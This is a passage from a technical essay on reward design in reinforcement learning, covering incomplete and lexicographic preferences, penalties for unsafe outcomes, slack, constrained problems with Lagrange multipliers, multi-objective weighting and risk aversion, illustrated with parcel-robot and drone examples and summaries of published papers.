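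A complete and transitive ranking prevents this. If the phone search is at least as good as the 29-minute plan, it must be better than the 30-minute plan, so the drone will not switch back.

Another way to prevent it is to plan ahead. An agent that compares whole policies at the start will reject "switch and switch back", because carrying on is better. Broome discusses a student who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. The student turns down a fairly safe journey, then accepts a more dangerous one the next day. Neither choice seems wrong on its own, but if he had seen all three options together, he should not have picked the dangerous journey. Reinforcement learning ranks whole policies, so this protection is available whenever the agent can foresee its options.

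To handle offers it can't foresee, the agent needs to remember which options it has given up. In earlier work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome suggested that choosing law over a career in music is also a decision against every worse career in music. We can turn this into a rule that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already given up. The drone has given up the 29-minute plan, so it refuses the 30-minute one and stays with the phone search. If its ranking is transitive and it may always keep its current plan, the drone can follow this rule without ever turning down an improvement. If an offer were better than the current plan but worse than something given up, the current plan would also be worse than the thing given up, and the drone would not be holding it.

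Broome thinks that sticking to earlier choices protects people only weakly, because they can rationally change their minds. He prefers an explanation from vagueness. In every sharpening, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey, so the student definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer to which choice was the mistake. This explains what went wrong but not what the student should do on the second day. A designer can do better than the student by programming the drone to keep the rule, but the drone's choices then depend on its history, so the state must record what it has given up.

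The sure-loss argument therefore shows only that an agent's choices have to fit together over time. An agent can achieve this with gaps in its ranking, so the argument does not establish completeness.

### Utility theory with gaps

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for preferences that may have gaps. Its utilities represent preferences in one direction only. If A is better than B, then A has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not show that A is better, because the two may be incomparable. (Aumann (1964) later corrected two of the theorems. One of them holds if, for example, a finite number of linear functions defines the preference order.)

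An agent that maximises such a utility function never picks an option that the designer considers worse than another available one. For the drone, any breach penalty between 10 and 60 would work. The theory does not determine which penalty to use, and once the designer has picked one, nobody can tell from the number alone which comparisons the designer intended and which result only from the choice of number.

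A set of utility functions keeps this information. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms correspond to a set U of ordinary utility functions, and that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. Option A is at least as good as option B if and only if every function in the set agrees:

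E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U

If U contains one function, this is the ordinary theory. If two functions disagree about which option is better, the options are incomparable.

The parcel robot's undecided designer placed the slow delivery between 0.8 and 0.95, and so in effect accepts every vase penalty v from 20 to 80. The long route has a return of 3 for every v in this range, and the table shows what the range implies at different breakage risks.

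| Breakage risk | Short route, v = 20 | Short route, v = 80 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.4 | 4.6 | Short route is better |
| 10% | 5 | −1 | None |
| 25% | 2 | −13 | Long route is better |

The penalties in the set all agree on which route is better when the risk is below 5% or above 20%. In between, the robot still has to choose a route. It could average over the set, but weighting every penalty between 20 and 80 equally is the same as setting v = 50. It could judge each policy by its worst case, which here is the same as setting v = 80. Both methods produce a complete ranking that the designer did not supply. The robot could also choose arbitrarily, remembering its earlier choices to avoid sure losses, or stop and ask someone.

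Unanimity among the functions in the set can rank two plans even when their results are incomparable in every case. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens to the drone's mission. Under the first plan, heads means a 29-minute delay and tails means a breach that affects 190 people. Under the second, heads means a breach that affects 200 people and tails means a 30-minute delay. Whichever way the coin falls, the two results are incomparable. But every function in the set ranks the first plan higher, because it offers a better version of each outcome at the same odds. The philosopher Caspar Hare also recommends the first plan in such cases. Others object that it's hard to say why that plan is better when it doesn't give a better result on either side of the coin, and the debate is still open.

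### The reward hypothesis and having to choose

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that the field too often takes for granted. They point out that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same unit. They conclude that reward functions can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. This seems right for incomparability, but it is too strong for incommensurability if the word means only that outcomes have no common unit in advance, because a designer who can rank all gambles obtains a unit from the ranking.

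They recommend that designers know what the axioms require and be open to other ways of describing goals. They don't want to abandon reward, and they say the hypothesis doesn't really deserve to be called a dogma.

Michael DeWeese gave a pragmatist reply when Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026, as Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. DeWeese argued that brains already use a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as eating an apple and walking on the beach. Apparent violations of the axioms may arise because limited brains take shortcuts. A related argument is that an agent has to choose anyway, so it might as well have a complete ranking.

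An agent has to choose, but choosing does not require a ranking. As Broome remarks, a person can rationally pick one of two options without thinking it better, and Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose, was irrational. A drone that reads the phones today has settled only one case, whereas a reward function with a penalty of 30 sets the exchange rate between privacy and delay for every future search. If DeWeese is right about dopamine, a single scale is a workable way to produce decisions, but it doesn't follow that the things compared already had values on that scale.

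A designer can still use ordinary reward functions and avoid much of the arbitrariness by computing the best policy at both ends of the acceptable range. At a breakage risk of 3%, the parcel robot's best route is the short one whether the penalty is 20 or 80, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them. At 10%, the best route differs between the two penalties, so somebody has to decide how much the vase matters.

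## Whether every harm has a finite price

With a penalty of v for breaking the vase, the parcel robot takes the short route whenever the risk of breakage is below 4/v. Raising v lowers this limit but never brings it to zero, so the robot will always accept some risk of breakage to save four steps.

The continuity axiom requires what Bowling and colleagues call a break-even point. For somebody who likes apples best, bananas second and chocolate least, there must be some coin bias at which tossing for an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as getting a banana.

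That is easy to accept for snacks, and probably for vases. But if a small child were beside the short route instead of the vase, a designer might insist that saving four steps is not worth any chance of injuring the child, however small. No finite v expresses that view. An infinite v doesn't either, because every policy with any risk of injury would then have an expected return of minus infinity. A robot that injures the child on one trip in a million would tie with one that does so on every trip.

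### Utilities with more than one part

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed how expected utility theory changes without the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on his theorem. With finitely many outcomes, a ranking of gambles satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if one can assign each outcome a vector (a list of d real numbers) such that the better gamble is always the one whose expected vector is lexicographically higher. Lexicographic order works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, so the second numbers matter only if the first are exactly equal, and so on down the list.

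If d = 1, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A ranking that violates continuity needs at least two components. The vectors are less unique than ordinary utilities because, besides rescaling each component by a positive factor and shifting it, we can add any multiple of an earlier component to a later one. This doesn't change the ranking, since the later component matters only when options tie on the earlier one.

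No formula can combine two numbers into one that preserves a lexicographic ordering of them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Scalar reward is not enough* and count it among their reasons for giving agents several rewards. The standard proof supposes that a single number did represent an ordering that compares policies first by their probability of safety and then, if those are equal, by speed. For each probability of safety, a fast policy and a slow one would get different numbers, which mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different probabilities could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

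The proof needs a continuum of safety levels. With only two levels, permitted and forbidden, one number is enough, because we can compress the ordinary values into the range from 0 to 1 and add 1 for anything permitted. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a similar compressing function to give permission priority over an action's own value. But the proof does apply to a robot that can only influence the probability of an accident, because its safety levels form a continuum.

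### An infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many numbers a ranking needs. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, Safety First, that settles this for a simple case. They assume one unsafe outcome, written o†, and require that for all gambles p and q between safe outcomes, and every probability ε greater than zero,

ε · o† + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q.

So any chance of o† makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, however good its other outcomes are. This violates continuity. Suppose o† is the injured child, and two safe outcomes are a quick delivery and a slow one. Continuity requires some gamble between the quick delivery and the injury to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. No such gamble exists, because the gamble is worse than the slow delivery if the probability of injury is above zero and better if it is zero.

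If the ranking of safe gambles is otherwise ordinary, two numbers per outcome are enough. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is its usual von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The first component of a gamble's expected utility is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected utility given safety, multiplied by the probability of safety. Shakerinava and colleagues describe it as just the expected utility given safety, which produces the same ranking because the second component matters only when the probabilities of disaster are equal.

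To calculate these utilities step by step, they assume that past events do not affect preferences about the future. For an event e followed by a course of events τ, the utility is

- (−1, 0) if e is the unsafe event, which ends the run;
- (0, r(e)) if e ends the run safely;
- (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ)) in all other cases.

Here r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is a discount factor that may vary between events. The first component passes back through the steps unchanged, so a disaster counts just as much a thousand steps away as one step away. The weight 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe.

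Suppose the parcel robot has a 10% chance of injuring the child at the second step of the short route, with no discounting. The last step is worth (0, 9). The second step leads to (0, 8) with probability 0.9 and to (−1, 0) with probability 0.1, which averages (−0.1, 7.2). Adding the first step gives (−0.1, 0.9 × (−1) + 7.2) = (−0.1, 6.3). The long route is worth (0, 3), so it wins on the first component, and it would still win if the risk were one in a billion. If we left out the weight and subtracted 1 for each step, a late accident would count as worse than an early one, although the designer regards all such accidents as equally bad.

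In an ordinary decision process, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for lexicographic decision processes, where rewards are vectors and a later component of the return matters only when all earlier components tie. It can fail for constrained problems, where the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the existence of an optimal policy of this simple kind does not depend on continuity.

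Their proof assumes that the discount factor on every component is below 1, but the recursion above uses a factor of exactly 1 for safety, so the theorem, taken literally, doesn't cover their main example. The gap seems easy to close for a finite environment in which the ordinary rewards are discounted. A policy that always picks an action with the lowest achievable probability of disaster achieves that probability overall, and choosing the best of these policies is an ordinary discounted problem.

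Shakerinava and colleagues also compare three ways of handling risk, using an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. Risk is measured by how much of the path lies inside the region. The penalty method minimises path length + λ × risk, the constraint method minimises path length while keeping risk at or below a limit δ, and the lexicographic method minimises risk first and path length second. The lexicographic path goes around the region, as does the constrained path when δ = 0. The penalty path cuts through the region because that is shorter, and so does the constrained path when δ is above zero.

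### How large a penalty is large enough

The path the penalty method produces in this example depends on λ. Suppose the region is round and risk is the length of the path inside it. Walking around the edge is at most 57% longer than walking straight across, so the penalty method also keeps the agent outside for any λ above 0.57.

Something similar is true of every finite environment. Only finitely many policies take one fixed action in each state, and one of these is always optimal, so we can compare them directly. Let Δ be the gap between the lowest accident risk among them and the next lowest. Let W be the largest amount by which the return of a riskier policy, before penalties, exceeds that of the best policy with the lowest risk. If each accident incurs a penalty of v, a riskier policy gains at most W and loses at least v × Δ. No riskier policy can be best if

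v > W/Δ.

The policies with the lowest risk all have the same expected penalty, so the one with the highest ordinary return is optimal, as under the lexicographic rule. For the parcel robot and the vase, W is 4 and Δ is 0.1, so the threshold is again 40. If the breakage risk on the short route were instead one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 4 million.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general formula for the penalty in tasks where every unsafe state ends the run. It uses the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, R_min and R_max, and two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability C is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of a safe ending. The paper proves that the best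 policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending if the penalty is greater than (R_max − R_min) × D/C and at least as severe as the worst ordinary reward. The reasoning is the same as above, with (R_max − R_min) × D as a cautious estimate of W and C as a cautious estimate of Δ.

Their claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe is too strong. Suppose a breakage ends the parcel robot's run, and the robot can choose only between the two routes. The formula then gives 10 × 7/0.1 = 700, although any penalty above 32 already makes the long route better. If the house had a second safe route, two different policies would be equally safe, so C would be zero and the formula would give no finite penalty, even though one exists.

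In practice, the agent doesn't calculate D or C. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the gap between them as the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. An ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained ones with cost limits of zero had many collisions. The agent with the learned penalty had far fewer, but its returns were lower.

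A designer can't avoid this calculation by picking an enormous penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of up to 5 in a small grid with a lava square. The agent learned to enter the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to learn when it was large.

Discounting makes the required penalty larger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe states in which the agent is stuck forever and receives a penalty of C at every step. The paper assumes that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and that after a safe action the agent can always stay safe. The unsafe action is then worse whenever C is greater than (R_max − R_min)/γᴴ − R_max. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 1.7 per step is enough if the disaster is at most 100 steps away. If it may be 500 steps away, the penalty has to be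 about 151.

So a designer who only wants the best policy can keep continuity if the environment is known and finite. But a finite penalty does not reproduce the lexicographic ordering of all policies. For example, we can set v = 50 for the vase and compare four ways of delivering the parcel.

| Policy | Breakage risk | Return with v = 50 | Rank with v = 50 | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
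| Long route | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Long route, but short on one trip in 1,000 | 0.01% | 2.999 | 2 | 3 |
| Short route | 10% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe detour of nine steps | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both methods rank the long route first. The penalty ranks the nine-step detour last, while the lexicographic ordering ranks it second because it is perfectly safe. A larger v would move the short route down, but for any finite v, a policy with a small enough chance of taking the short route still ranks above the detour. If training stops at an imperfect policy, a finite penalty may therefore leave the robot with a fast, slightly dangerous policy when a slow, safe one was available.

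The penalty also has to suit the environment, since a robot with v = 50 goes back to the short route if the risk there falls below 8%. A Safety First designer would not have to change anything.

### When nothing is perfectly safe

The long route has been perfectly safe so far, which is unrealistic. Suppose it carries a one-in-a-million risk of injuring somebody, and the robot could reduce this to 0.9 in a million by creeping for ten hours. Under Safety First, the robot should creep. If it could reduce the risk to zero by never leaving the starting point, it should stay there, although that was the worst policy under the original rewards. When every action carries a slightly different risk, exact ties hardly ever occur, so the second objective has almost no influence on the robot's behavior.

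Errors in risk estimates make this worse. Suppose a simulator runs each of two routes 10,000 times and records 12 accidents on the first and 11 on the second. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a strictly lexicographic agent that uses these estimates will take the second route even if it is an hour longer.

People accept small risks for small benefits. Someone who drives across town for a better dinner is slightly more likely to die that evening than someone who stays home, and few of us would call the trip irrational. Most drivers would probably still go if someone told them the probability, so they don't seem to be just ignoring it, as a defender of Safety First might claim. In such cases, "no risk is worth it" seems to mean that the benefit would have to be very large, not that no benefit would be large enough.

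Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice. They suggest applications in which the first objective is to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. Safety First is most plausible for such a rule if the system can obey it with certainty and still do useful work, because the second objective can then rank the different ways of obeying it.

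### Allowing some slack

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) consider a strict order too rigid because it rules out a large saving in exchange for a minimal risk. They introduce slack, an amount δ by which the first objective may fall short of its best possible value so that the agent can do better on the second. Their algorithm first finds the best achievable value for the first objective. In each state, it then keeps only the actions whose value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best, and chooses among these according to the second objective. The agent may lose up to (1 − γ)δ at every step, so the factor 1 − γ limits the total discounted loss to (1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ.

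Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of ten cities, with a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with a slack of 10 seconds, and fatigue comes second. When the driver is tired, fatigue comes first. In an example from Boston, the policy used direct roads for an alert driver and longer roads with self-driving for a tired one. On the New York map, the largest, the computation took about 12% longer than for a weighted sum of the two objectives. They also prove that no fixed weights can reproduce some policies of this kind. This does not conflict with the bound W/Δ, because their proof uses a priority order that changes from state to state.

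Guaranteeing a limit on total loss requires a much smaller slack for each decision. With γ = 0.99, a total slack of 10 seconds allows a loss of only 0.1 seconds per decision. A road that takes half a second longer is then forbidden, even if the driver would lose no time anywhere else. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), slacks small enough for the guarantees are generally too tight to express what users want. Designers can allow more slack per decision, and some researchers report that this works in practice, but the limit on total loss no longer holds.

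Slack also produces odd trade-offs when safety is the first objective. Suppose a robot may exceed the lowest possible accident risk by up to 5 percentage points, and one route has no risk. The robot will accept a 5% risk to save a single step, but it won't accept 5.1% no matter how many steps that would save.

An option that the robot never takes can also change its choice. For example, three routes could have risks of 0%, 4% and 8%, with the riskier routes being faster. When all three are available, the 8% route is outside the slack, so the robot takes the 4% route. Blocking the 0% route raises the lowest possible risk to 4%, which puts the 8% route within the slack, so the robot switches to it. No fixed ranking of the three routes, whether by one number or by several, can produce both choices. A fixed limit on the risk itself avoids this reversal but turns the task into a constrained problem.

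### Lexicographic learning in practice

Recent algorithms try to learn lexicographic policies with neural networks in settings where an agent can't list every action and discard the bad ones. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) computes a separate gradient for each objective, which is the change to the network that improves that objective fastest. It then projects the planned update so that, to a first approximation, the update doesn't make any higher-priority objective worse. In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, this method did better than two earlier lexicographic algorithms, which needed thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards. Its projection step was up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers.

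Lower priorities may take longer to learn. *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, 2025) bounds the total loss during learning. The bound for the i-th objective grows with the factor 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1), where λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict. At λ = 2, the factors for the first three objectives are 1, 3 and 7.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein apply lexicographic preferences with slack to side effects that the designer's model of the environment leaves out. Their agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback while it operates, and the method reduced the side effects in three test domains.

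*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents from recorded data, without new trial and error. Each round of training first reduces the safety cost and then raises the reward, with a penalty that grows whenever the cost exceeds a set limit. The agents stayed within the limit on all 12 simulated robot tasks. The table gives averages for LexiSafe and two of its competitors, with costs as a fraction of the limit.

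| Method | Reward, 5 Safety Gym tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Yang and colleagues consider LexiSafe the best because it has the highest reward among the safe methods. A strictly lexicographic ranking of these averages would put FISOR, which has the lowest cost in both groups, first and LexiSafe last. Despite its name, LexiSafe treats all costs below the limit as equally good, which makes it closer to slack than to Safety First.

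In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues also compared their method of training in stages with a weighted sum of reward, speeding and crashes. They gave speeding a weight of 1 and tried crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. No weight reliably kept the agent within the safety limits, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce violations. The agents trained in stages met the limits and still earned a high reward. Some weight may well make the safest policy optimal for this task. But crashes are rare, so a learner with a fixed set of recordings has to estimate the crash term from few examples, and a larger weight magnifies the errors in that estimate.

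## Several objectives, limits and risk in one expected sum

The simplest way to give an agent several objectives is to multiply each one by a weight and add the results, as the parcel robot's designer does with deliveries, steps and broken vases. Suppose the robot works in an office building with two floors. One reward function counts the parcels it delivers on the first floor, and another counts those on the second. The robot can spend the day on either floor and deliver 10 parcels there, or it can go back and forth, in which case it loses so much time in the lift that it delivers only 4 on each.

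### What weights can pick out

Let a first-floor parcel have weight w and a second-floor parcel 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Serving only the first floor scores 10w, serving only the second scores 10(1 − w), and going back and forth scores 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no w makes going back and forth the best policy. A designer who ranks policies by how many parcels the worse-served floor gets would still choose it, because that floor gets 4 parcels instead of none. If going back and forth brought 6 parcels to each floor, it would be the best policy for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

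Vamplew and colleagues describe the general pattern using the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Where the front curves inwards, no linear weighting of the objectives makes the policies there optimal.

Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies only by their expected returns on k reward functions. They prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces the whole ranking in the same environment, then a sum with fixed weights, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, reproduces it too. This is because two policies with the same k returns must tie, so the single reward's return can depend only on those k numbers. Mixing two policies in some proportion also mixes all their returns in the same proportion, and only a linear function (plus a constant) preserves every such mixture. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore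 cannot rank policies by their worst objective, by the number of targets they reach, by one objective subject to a limit on another, or lexicographically. One degenerate case is a worst-objective rule where the same objective always has the lowest return.

The economist John Harsanyi published a closely related theorem about combining the preferences of a group in 1955. Each member has a utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between any two gambles that give every member the same expected utility, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace members with reward functions and outcomes with courses of events. Their theorem needs its own proof because there may be infinitely many courses of events and the policies in one environment produce only some of the possible gambles.

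Harsanyi assumed that the group ranks gambles by expected utility. Someone who wants to favour the worse-served floor can reject that assumption, but may not need to, depending on what they mean by fairness.

### Fair on average or fair every day

The robot could also toss a coin each morning and spend the day on the floor the coin picks. Each floor then gets 5 parcels a day on average, more than if the robot goes back and forth.

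| Policy | Average deliveries per floor | The lower of the two averages | Deliveries to the worse-served floor each day, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First floor only | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second floor only | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Back and forth | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |

Skalse and Abate define their worst-case rule on expected returns, so it ranks the coin toss first, even though every day one of the floors gets nothing. A designer who wants both floors to receive parcels every day should use the last column, which ranks going back and forth first.

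The first kind of fairness conflicts with the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Heads wins an apple with the first coin and a banana with the second, while tails wins chocolate with both. Somebody who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however likely heads is, because the coins differ only in the prize for heads. The rule based on averages violates the axiom. It gives each single-floor policy a 0, so independence requires that mixing the two at even odds be no better than either, yet the rule gives the mixture a 5.

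If the coin picks the first floor, the second floor's expected share for that day drops to zero, so a robot that reapplied the rule would toss again after every result and never leave the lobby. To avoid this, it has to stick to its morning plan even though that plan is no longer best under the rule. A defender of coin tosses might reply that losing a fair toss is better than never having had a chance. This is plausible, but it makes the toss part of the outcome. If the state records whether the robot held a fair toss, an ordinary reward function can give points for holding one without violating independence.

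Fairness within each day is compatible with independence. The designer scores each complete day by the number of deliveries to the worse-served floor and ranks policies by their average score, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes. But this score is not a sum of fixed rewards for deliveries. A first-floor parcel adds 1 if the first floor is behind and nothing otherwise, so the reward depends on both counts, and the state has to include them. Skalse and Abate explain the failure of the worst-case rule in a similar way: the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. Their explanation fits daily fairness better than it fits the worst-case rule, because an agent can equalise averages by choosing at random.

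### Limits on an average

A designer can maximise one objective and put a limit on another, instead of weighing them against each other. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that such constrained problems can violate both independence and continuity. An agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice, so there are four possible histories, each with a total for a main reward r₁ and a second reward r₂.

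| History | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected r₁ while keeping the expected r₂ at 0 or above, and any gamble that meets the limit is better than any that doesn't. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, which has an expected r₁ of 0.5 and an expected r₂ of 0. LL has a higher r₁ but misses the limit, so A is better. If each is mixed with RR at even odds, the mixture with A has an expected r₁ of 0.25 and an expected r₂ of 0.5, while the mixture with LL has an expected r₁ of 0.5 and an expected r₂ of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with LL is now better because its r₁ is higher. This reversal violates independence. It happens because RR's surplus of r₂ offsets LL's shortfall.

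The published example against continuity uses RR as the worst option and calls it infeasible, although the table shows that RR meets the limit. The argument works with LR instead. An even gamble between LR and RR has an expected value of 0 on both rewards, so it meets the limit but is worse than A. LR alone misses the limit and is worse still. A gamble that yields LR with probability q, and A otherwise, has an expected r₂ of −q. It misses the limit for every q above zero, so no gamble between A and LR is exactly as good as the even gamble between LR and RR.

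Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes a case where a limit of this kind makes the best choice in one state depend on how likely the agent was to start in another, even though it didn't start there. The agent starts in a left state with probability β and in a right state otherwise. In the right state it collects 1 on both rewards. In the left state it can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, for +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least 0 across both starting states. The best policy moves right from the left state with probability 2/3 when β = 0.6, with probability 1/3 when β = 0.75, and never when β = 1.

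This is reasonable if the designer cares about an average. When a company runs a thousand vans under an annual emissions cap, a clean van offsets a dirty one. What matters is the fleet's total for the year, and the company could assign utilities to such totals without violating independence. An average is harder to defend as a limit on danger to people, because someone standing beside the short route gains nothing from the robot's safe trips elsewhere.

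### A multiplier as a learned price

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty. Suppose the parcel robot may break a vase on at most 5% of its trips, and the designer sets no separate penalty for breakage. The short route then has a return of 7 and a breakage risk of 10%, while the long route has a return of 3 and no risk. The robot does best by taking each route half the time, which gives an expected return of 5 and a risk of exactly 5%.

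A Lagrange multiplier λ charges the robot for exceeding the limit. The robot maximises

E[return] − λ × (E[breakages] − 0.05).

The term 0.05λ is the same for every policy, so for any fixed λ the robot faces an ordinary problem with a penalty of λ per broken vase. Szepesvári describes the multipliers as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one.

As before, the two routes tie at a penalty of 40. Below 40, the robot always takes the short route and breaks twice as many vases as the limit allows. Above 40, it always takes the long route and gives up 2 points of return that it could have earned within the limit. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes is worth 3, so the right policy is among the best ones, but so are policies that break the limit.

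Szepesvári gives a general argument. For any fixed price, the priced problem has a best policy that doesn't randomise. If solving that problem were always enough, such a policy would also solve the constrained problem, which is impossible when every solution has to randomise. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well, but only playing at random leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the robot needs a policy that would still be right if the price were free to change. (A fixed price does work for some limits. If the robot may break a vase on 10% of trips, any price below 40 gives the right policy.)

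A learning algorithm can find the penalty λ by trial and error, raising it when breakages exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. If the robot adapts fully to each value of λ before λ changes much, it switches back and forth between always taking the short route and always taking the long one. Szepesvári therefore recommends adjusting λ faster than the policy. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy settled at one half when he adjusted λ faster, although slowly and with oscillations, but kept swinging between the extremes when he adjusted λ more slowly. He notes that nearly all the papers that use two speeds adjust λ more slowly than the policy, and that he had not seen a complete analysis of his own version.

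Designers may prefer a policy that doesn't randomise. Szepesvári mentions a website that decides at random what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability. But it can be hard to check whether any non-random policy meets the limits. In his example, a robot must visit each of N rooms exactly once and return to the start, and it earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting room. If it never randomises, its discounted return is 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly when it makes such a tour, and two limits can force the return to equal that number. Checking whether the limits can be met therefore means solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. If randomisation is allowed and there is only one discount factor, the whole problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

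*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, including constrained problems and learning from an expert's behaviour. It shows that no stationary reward function, one that stays the same over time, can express such goals. The result doesn't rule out learning with a penalty that keeps changing during training, because the reward is then not stationary.

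Several rewards, each with a limit on its return, can mark out sets of acceptable policies that one reward cannot. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms forever, and the designer wants it to switch on the heater in exactly one of them, no matter which. An even mixture of the two acceptable policies takes the same actions in the same rooms, equally often, as an even mixture of "both heaters" and "no heater". Any single reward function therefore gives the two pairs the same average return, and cannot rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves a problem of this form with two rewards, which here would be +1 and −1 for switching on a heater. At γ = 0.9, the first return must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, which together keep the first return between 2 and 8. Switching on both heaters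 gives a first return of 10 and switching on neither gives 0, while the acceptable policies give about 5. Miura proves that limits on enough rewards can separate any set of acceptable non-random policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one.

### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

Expected return does not account for risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy whose return is always 5 with one whose return is 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, so a standard agent chooses it. A designer might well prefer the first, as most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000.

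Expected utility theory can represent this preference because utility doesn't have to be proportional to money. A concave utility function, which rises less steeply as the amount grows, makes an agent averse to risk. If utility is the square root of the return, the sure 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66. When the whole return arrives in a single reward at the end, the designer can use its square root as the reward. But when the return builds up over many transitions, taking the square root of each reward doesn't work, because the sum of the square roots is not the square root of the sum.

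Skalse and Abate prove that no other choice of rewards works either. If two reward functions with the same discount factor γ ≥ 0.5 rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then their returns satisfy G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0. The designer can therefore rescale or shift the returns but can't transform them nonlinearly, which rules out the square root, the logarithm, and the exponential and quadratic utilities that economists use. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but the condition excludes few practical cases because designers typically use at least 0.9.

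The requirement about all sequences matters more, because most sequences are impossible in any particular environment. If each state can be reached in only one way, as in a tree, the state determines the whole past. A reward that depends on the state can then depend on everything that came before, and any transformation of the return is possible. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting rewards would be wrong in a different one.

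### Adding the running total to the state

A risk-averse agent's best choice can depend on what it has already earned. Suppose an agent has a total of c so far, and its last decision is between the sure 5 and the gamble on 11. If the designer values the final total by its square root, the agent should take the sure 5 when

√(c + 5) > ½√(c + 11) + ½√c,

which holds for c below 10.125. Above that, it should gamble. An agent whose state doesn't include c can't follow this policy.

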